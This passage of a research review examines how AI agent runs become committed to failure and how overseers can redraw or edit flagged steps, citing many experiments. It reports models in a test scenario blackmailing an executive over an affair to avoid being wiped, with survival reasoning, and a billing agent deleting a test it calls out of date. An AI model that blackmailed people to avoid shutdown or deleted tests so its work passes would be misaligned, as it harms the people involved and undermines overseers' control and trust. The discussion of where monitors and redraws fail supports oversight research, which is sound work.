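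The length of the history does not seem to be the main cause of drift. *Technical Report* (2025), the study that introduced this trading simulation, replaced the first phase of a run with one long message that repeated a single token. This produced less drift than keeping the phase but replacing the agent's replies in it with repeated random sentences. The study concluded that agents were mainly continuing a pattern in their history.

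A fixed tendency can also become part of a trajectory's history. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the suggested wrong answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they chose one piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut this reasoning off after each sentence in turn, pasted each truncated version into a prompt without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

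The transplanted reasoning still pushed the model toward the hinted answer. The push usually grew gradually as more sentences were included, and no single sentence was responsible for most of it. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in reasoning written with a hint, which suggests that the hint also made the model less likely to reconsider.

While the hint is in the prompt, it biases each new sentence slightly, like a loaded coin. Those sentences keep some of their effect after the hint is gone, like balls added to an urn. An overseer who finds a misleading instruction therefore has to remove both the instruction and the reasoning it influenced. If the overseer goes back to an earlier step but leaves the instruction in place, the new reasoning will probably have the same slant.

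The selection of examples may exaggerate the effect. Macar and colleagues picked reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer, and some of it might have reached that answer without any hint. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the text carries a bias than of how much of that bias came from the hint.

### The same information in a different order

In the Pólya urn and the random coin, the order of past results makes no difference to the next one. Most agents probably lack this property. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, tested whether order matters when a request is ambiguous at first. In their example, a user wants help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes a board meeting and writes something upbeat. The user then explains that the review is an engineering postmortem, and the assistant adds the causes of the failure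 but keeps the tone of a board presentation.

The main dataset had 290 writing, planning and coding tasks. Each came in a full version, a version that opened with the clarified request and a version that opened with the ambiguous one. All three versions provided equivalent information by the end, but their success rates differed.

| Model | Full version | Clarified request first | Ambiguous request first |
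|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.2% | 50.0% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.3% | 55.4% | 45.7% |

The problem was worst in coding. When the ambiguous request came first, traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose. In another test, the models acknowledged the correction in 93.5% of coding tasks but changed their work accordingly in 86.4%. Lin and colleagues suggest that a mistaken assumption is harder to remove once interfaces and data structures depend on it. The same would apply in the billing case to code that the agent based on its theory of the tax table.

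These results are weaker evidence for commitment than the experiments with fixed openings. Models may respond to where information appears in the prompt for other reasons, such as giving more weight to recent text, and Lin and colleagues do not rule this out. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro to grade the answers, including its own.

### What repeated runs reveal

Most records of agents come from runs whose history nobody fixed or altered. Some closely resemble urns. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to peer A or peer B. A was right 60% of the time and B 50%. Before each choice, the model saw how often it had asked each peer and how often that peer had been right.

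They repeated this 30 times with each of Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5. For all three models, the runs clustered at the extremes, where A got almost none or almost all of the questions. The same split appeared when both peers were right half the time.

A simple rule can produce such a split. Suppose an agent asks each peer once and then always picks the one with the better record. There is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance that A fails and B succeeds. A's record is then 0%, and B's can never fall that low, so the agent stays with B, the worse peer, forever. Like the police officer, it learns nothing more about the option it has stopped choosing.

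All runs of a model start with the same instructions and an empty record, so a fixed preference for one peer cannot explain why they split, though it may contribute. When A was right only 10% of the time and B 50%, Qwen still often gave A nearly all the questions. Choi and colleagues suspect that it overreacted to early luck. But when each peer has been tried once, A will have succeeded and B failed only 5% of the time, so a fixed preference for the peer listed first seems at least as plausible. Swapping the labels would help distinguish the two explanations.

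Changing the rule for choosing also helped. In a version where peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 40%, Qwen mostly chose B in the last ten rounds of half its runs. This never happened when an outside program gave Qwen a score for each peer, with a bonus for peers Qwen had tried less. When Qwen had only the formula and had to calculate the scores itself, it happened in 23.3% of runs.

Other tasks look more like the coin. Mehta and Datta (2026, *When Agents Commit Too Soon*) ran an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for documents. It was right in all ten runs on 64 questions and wrong in all ten on 23. For those 23, another restart with the same model and tools would probably fail, but it might not be hopeless, because an agent with a 15% chance of success would still fail ten times in a row about 20% of the time.

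Mehta and Datta tested whether they could tell that an agent had settled on a course from the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it reads the history. They compared these states at step 4 across the ten runs of each question. When the states were more similar, the runs tended to vary less in how many steps they took (correlation −0.35).

The documents the runs had retrieved explained most of this. Their similarity predicted the variation better than the hidden states did, with a correlation of −0.63, and after Mehta and Datta controlled for the documents' full text, the hidden states added almost nothing. The association between hidden states and variation was also absent on hard questions. Hidden-state similarity didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones either. It averaged 0.903 for questions the agent usually got right and 0.932 for those on which it consistently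 gave a wrong answer, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Similar hidden states can therefore indicate that runs are on a stable course, but not that the course is bad or that earlier steps caused it.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, measured whether success at one step correlates with success at others. In chains of four unrelated questions, they found a positive correlation in only one of four conditions, when the model answered math problems in a shared context (0.089, 95% interval 0.023 to 0.159). This is weak evidence that success is correlated across steps, because they ran four tests without correcting for multiple testing.

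They found more dependence in ALFWorld, where an agent acts on a simulated household and sees the results. They labeled each step using a planning program that calculated how far the agent was from its goal afterward. Across 512 runs of 134 games by a Qwen agent, the correlation between success at a step and success at all earlier steps was 0.079. But early and late steps both tend to be good in an easy game, even if neither affects the other. Each game had about four runs, and comparing only runs of the same game reduced the correlation to 0.035. More than half of the apparent dependence therefore reflected differences between games.

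The result also depends on what counts as success. The correlation is 0.035 if every step that does not take the agent further from its goal counts, and 0.395 if a step has to make progress. A Llama agent showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.021, which is indistinguishable from zero, under the lenient definition and 0.265 under the strict one.

Comparing runs of the same game rules out the game's difficulty as an explanation, but it cannot separate the effect of the text the model reads from the effect of the situation the agent has created. An agent that has left a pan in the wrong room has more work to do, even if its earlier mistakes don't affect how it reasons.

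### Where the comparison with urns breaks down

Some steps in a trajectory affect the outcome more than others, whereas every ball in a Pólya urn counts equally. The misleading hint's effect was spread over many sentences, but a single file search was enough to commit Shen and colleagues' coding agent to failure. Counting suspicious steps is therefore a poor way to estimate how committed a run is.

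New observations can also outweigh a long history. Suppose the billing agent's steps so far put the odds at 5 to 1 that the tax table is at fault. It then runs a test whose result is 20 times as likely if the rounding function is at fault. A reasoner who weighs the evidence correctly would now favor the rounding function by 4 to 1. An urn with five white balls and one black would need 19 black draws in a row to reach the same odds. But the agent has to run such a test and take the result seriously, and a mistaken diagnosis can make both less likely.

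Agents also recover from mistakes, but not always in time. In the Qwen agent's ALFWorld runs with at least one wrong step, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through on average. In 60% of these runs, the agent later got at least as close to the goal as it had been before, yet only 10% of them ended in success. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* attributes this to the agent using so many of its 50 steps to undo the damage that too few were left to finish the task. Unlike an urn, an agent has a step limit, so a run can be committed to failure even if the agent no longer believes anything false.

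Finally, unlike a ball in an urn, text in a history can refer to other text and cancel it. In a small test, *Clarification Is Not Correction* compared an ordinary clarification with an explicit instruction to discard earlier assumptions and start again from the clarified request. With the explicit instruction, success rose from 17.5% to 27.5% and the graders' measure of leftover assumptions fell from 0.10 to zero, even though the old text was still in the history.

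## Redrawing or rewriting the flagged step

When an overseer redraws a flagged step, the model starts from the same history that produced the step in the first place. Suppose it takes the flagged action from that history with probability p. If the draws are independent, k redraws all repeat the action with probability pᵏ, so at least one of them differs with probability

1 − pᵏ.

Suppose each redraw independently has probability p of repeating the flagged action. The chance that at least one of eight redraws differs is then 83% if p is 0.8, but only 0.8% if p is 0.999. At p = 0.999, the overseer would need 693 redraws for an even chance of seeing the model do anything else.

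Overseers seldom know p, the probability that the model repeats the flagged action, and a few redraws estimate it poorly. An action with p = 0.7 comes up eight times in a row about 6% of the time. An average p can also mislead. If the model repeats half of all flagged actions with probability 0.6 and the other half with probability 0.999, the average p is about 0.8, but eight redraws produce a different action in only about half of the cases, because the nearly certain actions almost never change.

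The sampling temperature also affects p. When a step depends on a choice between two tokens, changing the temperature from 1 to T raises the odds between them to the power 1/T. A token favored 4 to 1 at temperature 1 is favored 32 to 1 at temperature 0.4. The chance that at least one of eight redraws picks the other token then falls from 83% to 22%.

The result also depends on how much of the step the overseer redraws. If the billing agent has already written "this test is out of date, so I'll delete it", redrawing only the action will almost certainly produce the deletion again. Redrawing the reasoning too gives the agent a chance not to write that sentence.

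### A different action, a better action, a better ending

A redraw rescues a run only if the new action differs from the flagged one, the new action is good, and the run then succeeds. With the earlier figures for the billing case, the agent leaves the test alone in 50% of redraws. It questions the diagnosis in 12% of those, and 50% of the runs in which it does so succeed. One redraw therefore rescues the run in this way 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.5 = 3% of the time.

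If the overseer redraws up to eight times and keeps the first draw that leaves the test alone, the chance of getting such a draw rises from 0.5 to 0.996. More draws make a different action more likely but don't make that action any better, so the other two probabilities stay at 0.12 and 0.5, and the product only reaches 6%.

Forcing a different action can even produce a worse one. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes a test with a web agent that picks its next action from a list. The researchers removed the valid action the agent had chosen and ran the model again. In 38% of cases, the agent invented an unavailable action. One step later, the altered run and the original chose the same action only 28% of the time. The test measures the risk of ruling an action out, but the removed actions were not mistakes, so redrawing a bad action may go better.

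A correction can also backfire when its author has seen the whole run. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) study agents that handle refunds, orders and stock for a simulated online shop. They restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace the agent's action with one that another model proposes, and let the agent finish the task five times. As a control, they replay the original action from the same point five times.

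In one run, the agent issued a series of refunds for late deliveries and then sent the customer an incomplete email. Nine models proposed a better email at step 43. With each of these emails, the agent succeeded in at least four of five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email. Another model changed the last refund, at step 42, from €2.66 to €12.26. All five attempts then failed, whereas three of five succeeded with the original refund.

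In those three successes, the step itself was unchanged, but everything after it ran again, so the agent had another chance to write the email. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) identifies this as a general problem with judging steps by redrawing them. Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, including the step that decided the outcome, so an early step that has nothing to do with the failure can seem to matter. The control in *ReplayRCA* removes this effect. Without such a control, an overseer may credit a redraw with a rescue that would have been just as likely if the agent had repeated its original action and continued from there.

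A successful redraw does not prove that the step alone caused the failure. Shah describes failures that occur only when two steps both go wrong. Fixing either step prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible when tested separately.

### When the agent is almost certain to repeat its mistake

*PIVOTOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares a plain redraw with a correct replacement on ALFWorld, the simulated household. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, attempted 140 tasks, such as heating an egg, with at most 30 turns for each. ALFWorld's oracle, a program that reads the complete state of the household, calculates the shortest series of actions that would finish the task. The paper calls an action a pivotal mistake if it makes that series longer or the task impossible.

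The model failed 111 tasks, and 72 of the failed runs contained a pivotal mistake. He and colleagues went back to the first such mistake in each run and had the same model continue from there under several conditions, four to eight times each.

| Condition | Runs that succeed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 8.2% | 3.8–13.0% |
| The model redraws the mistaken step | 6.9% | 2.4–12.2% |
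| The oracle's action replaces a random later step | 17.2% | 8.3–27.5% |
| The oracle's action replaces the mistake | 59.0% | 48.3–69.8% |
| The mistake stays and the oracle chooses the next two actions | 58.3% | 47.6–69.1% |

The plain redraw made no detectable difference. The median probability of the mistaken action was 0.999, so at half of these steps, eight redraws would have less than a 1% chance of producing a different action. The runs also used a temperature of 0.4, which makes unlikely actions even rarer.

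He and colleagues then trained the model for 120 steps with on-policy distillation, a standard method in which a copy of the model with extra information scores every token of the model's own runs. This almost eliminated the original mistakes, whose median probability fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. But the probability of the oracle's action stayed below 1% at every step where the model had made one of these mistakes, even though its median rose by ten orders of magnitude. At 1%, eight draws would include the oracle's action less than 8% of the time.

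So a different action had become practically certain at a typical pivotal step, but the outcomes hardly improved. Of the 72 tasks, the trained model again failed about seven in ten and repeated the same kind of mistake in about half. Across all 140 tasks, the overall failure rate fell from 79% to 56%, but the rate of failures involving a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The 1% figure is a little too low as a measure of good actions, since another action may sometimes be as good as the oracle's.

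Replacing the mistake with the oracle's action raised success to 59%, so about four in ten runs still failed after a correct step. More surprisingly, success was 58% in the last row, where the mistake stayed in both the history and the household, so most of these mistakes were evidently reversible. An agent that has picked up a tomato when it needs an egg can put the tomato down, but the untrained model put it in the microwave and never found the egg.

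These runs were committed to failure by the definition used here, because the agent succeeded only 8% of the time when it continued by itself. Yet two good actions were usually enough to make success more likely than not. A low prefix value can therefore mean that the agent will not find a successful continuation, even when one exists. In such cases, the overseer doesn't have to remove the flagged step if they can supply the next few.

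In this experiment, the model's input included only the last five turns of its history, so the text of a mistake soon dropped out. This may have made recovery easier. A coding agent that keeps its whole history would still have any earlier wrong diagnosis in its input.

### What the oracle contributed

The oracle had information about which action was the first pivotal mistake and about parts of the household that the agent had not seen. For example, it could direct an agent looking for a spatula to the right drawer. Some of the improvement to 59% and 58% therefore probably came from information that a human overseer reading only the agent's history could not have supplied.

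Other models can find the mistakes moderately well without the oracle. In a test by He and colleagues, two larger models read failed runs, including how they ended, and named up to five steps where the agent might have gone wrong. On average, at least one of these was within one turn of the first pivotal mistake 78% of the time, compared with 31% for the same number of random guesses.

There is also evidence that an agent can recover using only what it sees. He et al. trained Qwen3-8B with their own method, in which a larger model suggests actions at a mistake and for the next few turns. They put the trained model into the same 72 runs, just after the pivotal mistake, and let it continue without help. It finished the task 72.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the untrained model, 20.3% for standard distillation, and 45.8% for a version of the new method that taught the model only to avoid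 mistakes.

Neither the oracle nor the larger model took part in these continuations, so the agent could recover from most of the situations using ordinary observations. But training on household tasks of the same kind had changed the agent, as lowering q changes an urn's rule. An overseer who catches a mistake in a running agent usually has to work with the agent without retraining it.

*ReplayRCA* comes closer to that position. Canale and Soulis gave 13 models the full records of 62 failed runs from the simulated shop. They told each model that the run had failed but not why, and let it propose one replacement action at any step. The replacement could affect the agent only through the shop's state and the action's result, because the software discarded or shortened any free text that could have carried advice.

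The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over the control (95% interval 40 to 63), and the weakest raised it by 32.3 points. Canale and Soulis found no statistically reliable difference between any two models, so the ranking means little. The size of the improvement matters more because it shows that one well-chosen action can often redirect a run without an oracle.

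Some replacements did the faulty operation correctly, such as issuing the right refund, and these raised success by 46.5 points. Others made the agent read a document or an order it had skipped but left the decision to the agent, and these raised success by 41.1 points. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of replacement were used on different failures, but it suggests that an overseer who can see which evidence is missing may not need to know the answer. In the billing case, opening the rounding function might help almost as much as fixing it.

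Five of the failures were not repaired by any model. Canale and Soulis point out that some runs contain several independent mistakes, which a single action cannot repair. The successes also depended on a favorable setup. The models saw how each run ended before choosing where to intervene, and the software restored the shop to its state at that point, so the correction combined an edit with a rollback. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

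### Ideas that return after a redraw

Even if a redraw removes a suspicious sentence, the same idea may appear a few lines later. Macar and colleagues, whose hint experiment showed that biased reasoning can outlast its cause, also measured how hard it is to get rid of an idea. In their test scenario, a model works as a company's email assistant. The model learns from the inbox that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair.

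From each of four models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 pieces of reasoning that led to blackmail. They measured a sentence's resilience by repeating the following procedure.

1. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and have the model write the rest again.
2. Search the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. A separate language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and similar lists indicate similar meanings.
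3. If the closest sentence is more similar than a set threshold, count one return, move to that sentence, and redraw from there.
4. Stop when no sentence passes the threshold or the count reaches a set limit.

The final count is the resilience score. If the idea came back with the same probability r in every round, the average score without a limit would be r/(1 − r). An average score of 1 would then mean the idea has a 50% chance of coming back in each round, and a score of 4 would mean an 80% chance.

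Statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest scores in all four models, at roughly 1 to 4. Statements about the blackmail plan were harder to remove. Even the survival statements often came back at least once, but the threshold for counting a return was the median similarity, so a loosely related sentence could qualify.

Macar and colleagues also measured how much each sentence affects the outcome. Their method builds on *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), which judges a sentence by how the final answers change when the model redraws everything from that point. They sorted responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. Let Q(a) be the probability of outcome a when the original sentence stays, and P(a) its probability when a redraw puts a sentence with a different meaning in its place. The sentence's counterfactual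 importance is

Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)),

summed over the six outcomes. It is zero if removing the sentence leaves the outcomes unchanged.

By this measure, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important. One reason is that an idea can return later and still have its effect, so removing it once underestimates its importance. Macar and colleagues therefore calculated a stricter measure using only the continuations in which the idea never came back. Survival statements then scored only about 0.001 to 0.003, lower than planning statements. With just two outcomes, a score of 0.003 is roughly equivalent to moving a probability from 50% to 54%.

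Part of this contrast may come from how the stricter measure selects continuations. Reasoning that ends in blackmail usually contains a sentence planning it, so keeping only continuations without such a sentence tends to select those that do not end in blackmail, whatever the removed sentence contributed. Statements about survival are less closely tied to the outcome, so the same selection affects them less.

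The low importance of survival statements is harder to explain away, because inserting them also had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. Macar and colleagues describe this as a null finding about the written statements, which does not rule out a role for self-preservation inside the model. But it suggests that redrawing the most alarming sentence may not prevent blackmail. A monitor might flag the sentence about survival and redraw until it disappears, while the plan to use the affair remains.

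Planning statements are a better target, but a single redraw is often not enough. The overseer has to keep watching for the plan and redraw each time it returns. In the billing case, an agent that leaves the test alone at step 30 may decide to delete it at step 33, for the same reason as before.

### Inserted sentences and selected redraws

An overseer can also add a sentence that might change the agent's decision, such as "But wait, is this really the right approach?" The sentence may work less well if the model would not have written it at that point. Macar and colleagues call an edit on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text from the preceding reasoning, and off-policy otherwise.

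The researchers compared on-policy and off-policy insertions in the blackmail scenario and a related whistleblowing scenario. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, mentioned consequences or otherwise invited the model to reconsider. The researchers wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's reasoning or from the same model's reasoning in a different run. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many candidates at the insertion point and kept those with the intended meaning.

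The off-policy sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. The selected redraws had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the behavior. The result was similar whether Macar and colleagues intervened at the most influential sentences or at random ones. They also tried an agent that used the probability the model assigned to each word to write its insertions, but these were still less effective than the selected redraws.

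A language model also judged how the reasoning changed immediately after each insertion. The table shows the share of insertions with no visible effect, including those in a third test on mathematics problems.

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different run | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
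| Selected from redraws at that point | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The advantage of on-policy text does not hold for every task. In the two decision scenarios, the model ignored selected redraws least often, but in mathematics it ignored them most often. Handwritten sentences also changed its approach in mathematics more often than selected redraws did, in 64.7% of cases compared with 55.1%. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. For example, "Check the sign in the second line" makes sense whoever wrote it.

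A change of plan is also a poor measure of success. In the blackmail scenario, all four kinds of insertion changed the model's plan between 62% and 67% of the time, but their effects on the final outcome differed greatly. In one example, the handwritten question about the right approach led the model to drop one plan for stopping the wipe and consider using the executive's affair instead. An inserted message can also harm a run that was going well.

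A plain redraw might not have worked, even though the selected sentences did. As in the billing case, picking one draw out of many can put the run on a path the model would rarely take, whereas a plain redraw leaves every possible step with its usual probability.

Selection also works only if the model sometimes produces the step the overseer wants. In ALFWorld, the correct action was so rare that even a large batch of redraws might not have contained it.

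The wording of the sentences may also explain part of the difference. One selected redraw, "However, that's speculative", responded to a particular idea about who might have the executive's passcode. Handwritten doubts such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this" don't address any particular claim. A handwritten objection to the specific claim might work better than these stock phrases did.

All of this evidence comes from open models released by 2025, each writing a single stretch of reasoning in response to one prompt. The models did not run commands or receive results between sentences. In a long tool-using trajectory, a new observation could reinforce an inserted doubt or make it irrelevant, and files changed earlier would remain changed. The method also takes a lot of compute. Drawing 100 continuations per sentence for 100 sentences of reasoning requires 10,000 continuations, so Macar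 and colleagues consider it more suitable for analysis afterward than for monitoring a live run.

### Redrawing only the final answer

Redrawing the last step of a run is the cleanest test of a redraw, because no later steps are redrawn with it. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, ran this test in AgentClinic, a simulation in which a doctor agent questions a patient, orders medical tests and gives a diagnosis. For each of four models, they chose 20 cases that the model had sometimes diagnosed correctly and sometimes incorrectly. They took ten runs of each case, kept everything up to the final diagnosis, and had the same model write the diagnosis ten more times.

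| Model | All ten right or all ten wrong | Three to seven right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% of runs | 34% of runs |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 3% |

For GPT-5-mini, a third of the interviews could still lead to a right or wrong diagnosis, depending largely on how the last step was drawn. Redrawing that step could fix many of the wrong diagnoses, but a plain redraw leaves the average result unchanged, so redrawing all of them would on average turn as many right diagnoses wrong. Redrawing helps the overseer only if the monitor flags wrong diagnoses more often than right ones, and it can't fix runs whose interviews never lead to a correct diagnosis.

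GPT-5.6-Terra's results were almost completely fixed before the last step. The model had reached both right and wrong diagnoses in these cases, so most of the variation must have come from the questions it asked, the tests it ordered and the answers it received during the interviews. An overseer would usually have to change something in the interview to change a wrong diagnosis.

The table somewhat overstates how fixed the results were. An interview that leads to a correct diagnosis 90% of the time will still produce ten correct diagnoses in a row about 35% of the time. Gill and colleagues also recorded only whether each diagnosis was right, so ten wrong answers count as a fixed result even if they name different diseases.

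It is also unclear how much the medical tests contributed. When Gill and colleagues stopped the doctor agent from ordering tests, they could not confirm a meaningful drop in accuracy in 83% of GPT-5-mini's cases, 72% of Qwen's and 62% of DeepSeek's. The diagnosis in many cases may therefore have depended on the patient's answers and the model's medical knowledge. They did not report this comparison for GPT-5.6-Terra, so its results show that something earlier in the run had settled the diagnosis, but not which step.

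## Where in a trajectory the outcome is settled

Researchers can find the step that settled an outcome by letting an agent continue from many points in the same run and seeing where its chance of success falls. Shen and colleagues did this for 107 failed runs of two coding agents.

### Measuring prefix value along a run

Both agents attempted each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified eight times, with at most 100 steps per run. The main agent used Qwen3.6-27B, and the second used the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The main agent solved 77 tasks on every attempt and 28 on none. Prefix value cannot fall on a task that an agent never solves, so Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from tasks with two to six successes. The main agent had only 21 such tasks.

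To measure the prefix value after a given step, they started a fresh copy of the environment and reran the recorded commands up to that step. After each command, they compared the output and the changed files with the record. They dropped any run that differed, about a quarter of the total, mostly because some command printed random values. For the remaining runs, they gave the agent its recorded history, let it continue with a new random seed, and tested the code it produced. They estimated V(hₜ) as the share of continuations that succeeded.

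Testing every step this way would cost too much, so the search has four stages.

1. Run eight continuations from the start, from every fifth step up to step 50, and from every tenth step after that.
2. Where neighboring estimates differ by at least 0.25, test the midpoint and keep halving the gap to narrow down where the drop occurs.
3. Raise the number of continuations to 32 on both sides of the largest drop.
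4. Run 24 continuations from the first point without a success, then search backward for the earliest point that also has none.

The drop at step t, and its share of the total loss, are

Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ) and ρₜ = Δₜ / V(h₀).

A failed run starts at V(h₀) and ends at zero, so its drops add up to V(h₀) and its shares add up to 1. In the billing case, the wrong diagnosis accounts for 0.35/0.50 = 70% of the loss, the edit for 20% and the deletion for 6%. The remaining 4% of the loss occurs when the run ends. A step that improves the agent's prospects has a negative share.

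The drop Δₜ is also the average gain from a plain redraw of step t, provided the environment goes back too.

### How certain a point of no return is

A row of failed continuations can't prove that success has become impossible. It can only put a limit on how likely success still is. Shen and colleagues use the Wilson bound, a standard confidence limit for proportions. After n continuations without a success, the one-sided 95% upper bound is

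z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.645.

With no successes in 24 attempts, the upper bound on the success rate is 2.71/26.71, or about 0.10. Certifying a point of no return requires a bound below 0.15, and a single success among the 24 would raise it above that limit.

The certificate therefore means the agent's chance of success is probably below 15%. An agent with a 5% chance would still fail 24 times in a row 29% of the time. To show that the chance of recovery, or of some harmful ending, is below 1 in 1,000, an overseer would need to run about 2,700 continuations from the same history without seeing one.

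The definition of a point of no return also requires the prefix value to stay low at every later step, but the search doesn't test them all. In one run on the documentation tool Sphinx, the search certified step 76 as the point of no return, yet four of eight continuations from step 94 succeeded, as did all eight from step 96. The original run had apparently made a rare recovery and then failed in its last few steps.

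### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues call a loss a cliff if a single drop makes up at least half of it, and erosion otherwise. They measure the drops on a smoothed curve that can only fall, because random ups and downs would otherwise look like many small losses. The billing run would be a cliff because 70% of its loss came at step 6.

| | Main agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 68% | 34% |
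| Failed runs measured | 47 | 60 |
| Continuations | 15,576 | 20,720 |
| Sudden losses | 17 | 20 |
| Gradual losses | 30 | 40 |
| Median position of the largest drop | 28% of the run | 27% of the run |
| Median gap from there to the point of no return | 6 steps | 19 steps |

In 35 of the main agent's 47 runs, the decisive step (the one with the largest drop) came at or before the first edit to the code. The agent was usually reading files or running small tests at the time. Reading made up 81% of the decisive steps but also 75% of all steps, so a monitor couldn't pick out the decisive step by its type.

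One sudden loss occurred in a task about proxy settings in the Python library Requests. At step 24, the agent decided that a security fix in Python explained the fault, and at step 25 it wrote a script to test that idea. Successful continuations fell from 6 of 16 to 2 of 24, and the point of no return came four steps later. The loss was gradual in a task on the algebra library SymPy, where the agent suspected the wrong function at step 7. Its chance of success fell from about three in four at step 5 to almost nothing by step 28, and no single step accounted for much of the drop.

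Shen and colleagues read four runs closely and conclude that the decisive step is usually the one where the agent adopts a wrong diagnosis. Four runs is a small sample, but the drops occur early, which fits this explanation.

The exact step is much less certain than the general region. With 32 continuations, each estimate has a standard error of about 0.08, and only 13 of the main agent's 47 largest drops had that many continuations on both sides. When Shen and colleagues simulated their search on their measured curves, it found the exact step with the largest drop in 28% of attempts and came within three steps of it in 47%. When the loss is gradual, several drops are similar in size, so there may be no decisive step.

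### Where readers place the first mistake

The usual way to find where a run went wrong is to have a person or a language model read it and mark the earliest mistake. Shen and colleagues had four OpenAI models do this for the main agent's failed runs. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software engineering background did the same for 30 of them. The table shows where the marked steps fell relative to the largest drop and the point of no return.

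| Reader | Before the drop | At the drop | After it, up to the point of no return | After the point of no return | No mistake found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 |
| Human | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

Only 7 of the 188 answers from the four OpenAI models identified the decisive step. The two GPT-6 models nearly always chose the same step, so together they provide little more evidence than one model would. They tended to choose a step before the decisive one, while o3 tended to choose a step after it.

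Because the decisive step is itself uncertain, the more reliable test is to measure how much the chance of success drops at the step a reader marked. Shen and colleagues ran at least 16 continuations from just before and just after each of 95 steps that the four models had marked. The chance of success did not fall at 64 of these steps (67%), fell by less than 0.2 at 27, and fell by 0.2 or more at only 4. For the second agent, there was no drop at 63% of the steps the models marked. The human did slightly better on a much smaller sample, with no drop at 5 of 10 steps.

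Sixteen continuations on each side are too few to rule out a modest drop. If the rate truly fell from 0.40 to 0.20, the samples would still show no drop about one time in seven. Some marked steps also came after the point of no return, when the rate was already so low that it had little room to fall.

The GPT-6 models also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. The human did so in one, and Claude in none. Shen and colleagues treat these marks as false alarms, but they measured prefix values only in failed runs. The agent may have made a real mistake in some of the successful runs and recovered.

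### Mistakes without a drop

A step can be a serious mistake and still cause almost no drop, because the drop is measured against what the same agent would have done on average. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of how to find critical errors in agent runs, uses a common definition of a decisive error that compares the step with a correct one instead. A step is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would have turned failure into success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones going correctly.

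Suppose an agent makes a particular mistake 95% of the time. Its chance of success is 0.60 if it avoids the mistake and 0.02 if it doesn't. The prefix value just before that step is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.02, or about 0.05. Making the mistake lowers the value by only 0.03, although a correct action would have raised it by 0.55.

Something similar happened in He and colleagues' household simulation, where simply resampling the step made no difference but the oracle's actions often rescued the run. A prefix-value curve would show no drop for most of those steps.

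Resampling the 64 steps without a drop would not have helped this agent on average, though editing them might have. The readers could still be right about what counts as a mistake.

A monitor that reacts to visible symptoms can also react too late. Shen and colleagues list the first explicit failure signal in each of the main agent's runs, such as an error trace or a failing test after the first edit. The signal came after the point of no return in 24 of the 47 runs, and 7 runs had no signal. A monitor waiting for this signal would have been in time in only 16 runs.

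The deleted test in the billing case is a symptom of this kind. It strongly suggests that the run has gone wrong, but it is not a reliable guide to where to intervene. Shen and colleagues found the same problem in practice. Restarting at measured points raised expected success, but restarting at the points the models labelled did not.

### Travel plans that fail at the last step

In *PIVOT*, Zhang, Popa and colleagues (2026) used a simpler test on agents that plan trips. The agent searches for trains, hotels and restaurants, then writes an itinerary that must meet all the user's requirements. For a failed run, they kept the first k steps with their tool results and had a fixed model finish the task. They took the last k from which that model could still satisfy the violated requirement as the point where the error was locked in.

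The point that settled the outcome was located in 20 cases. It was in the middle of the run in 14, at the first step in 4 and at the last step in 2. In one example, the agent searched for a restaurant the user had insisted on, got "not found", and gave up without trying other spellings. It produced the itinerary without the restaurant much later.

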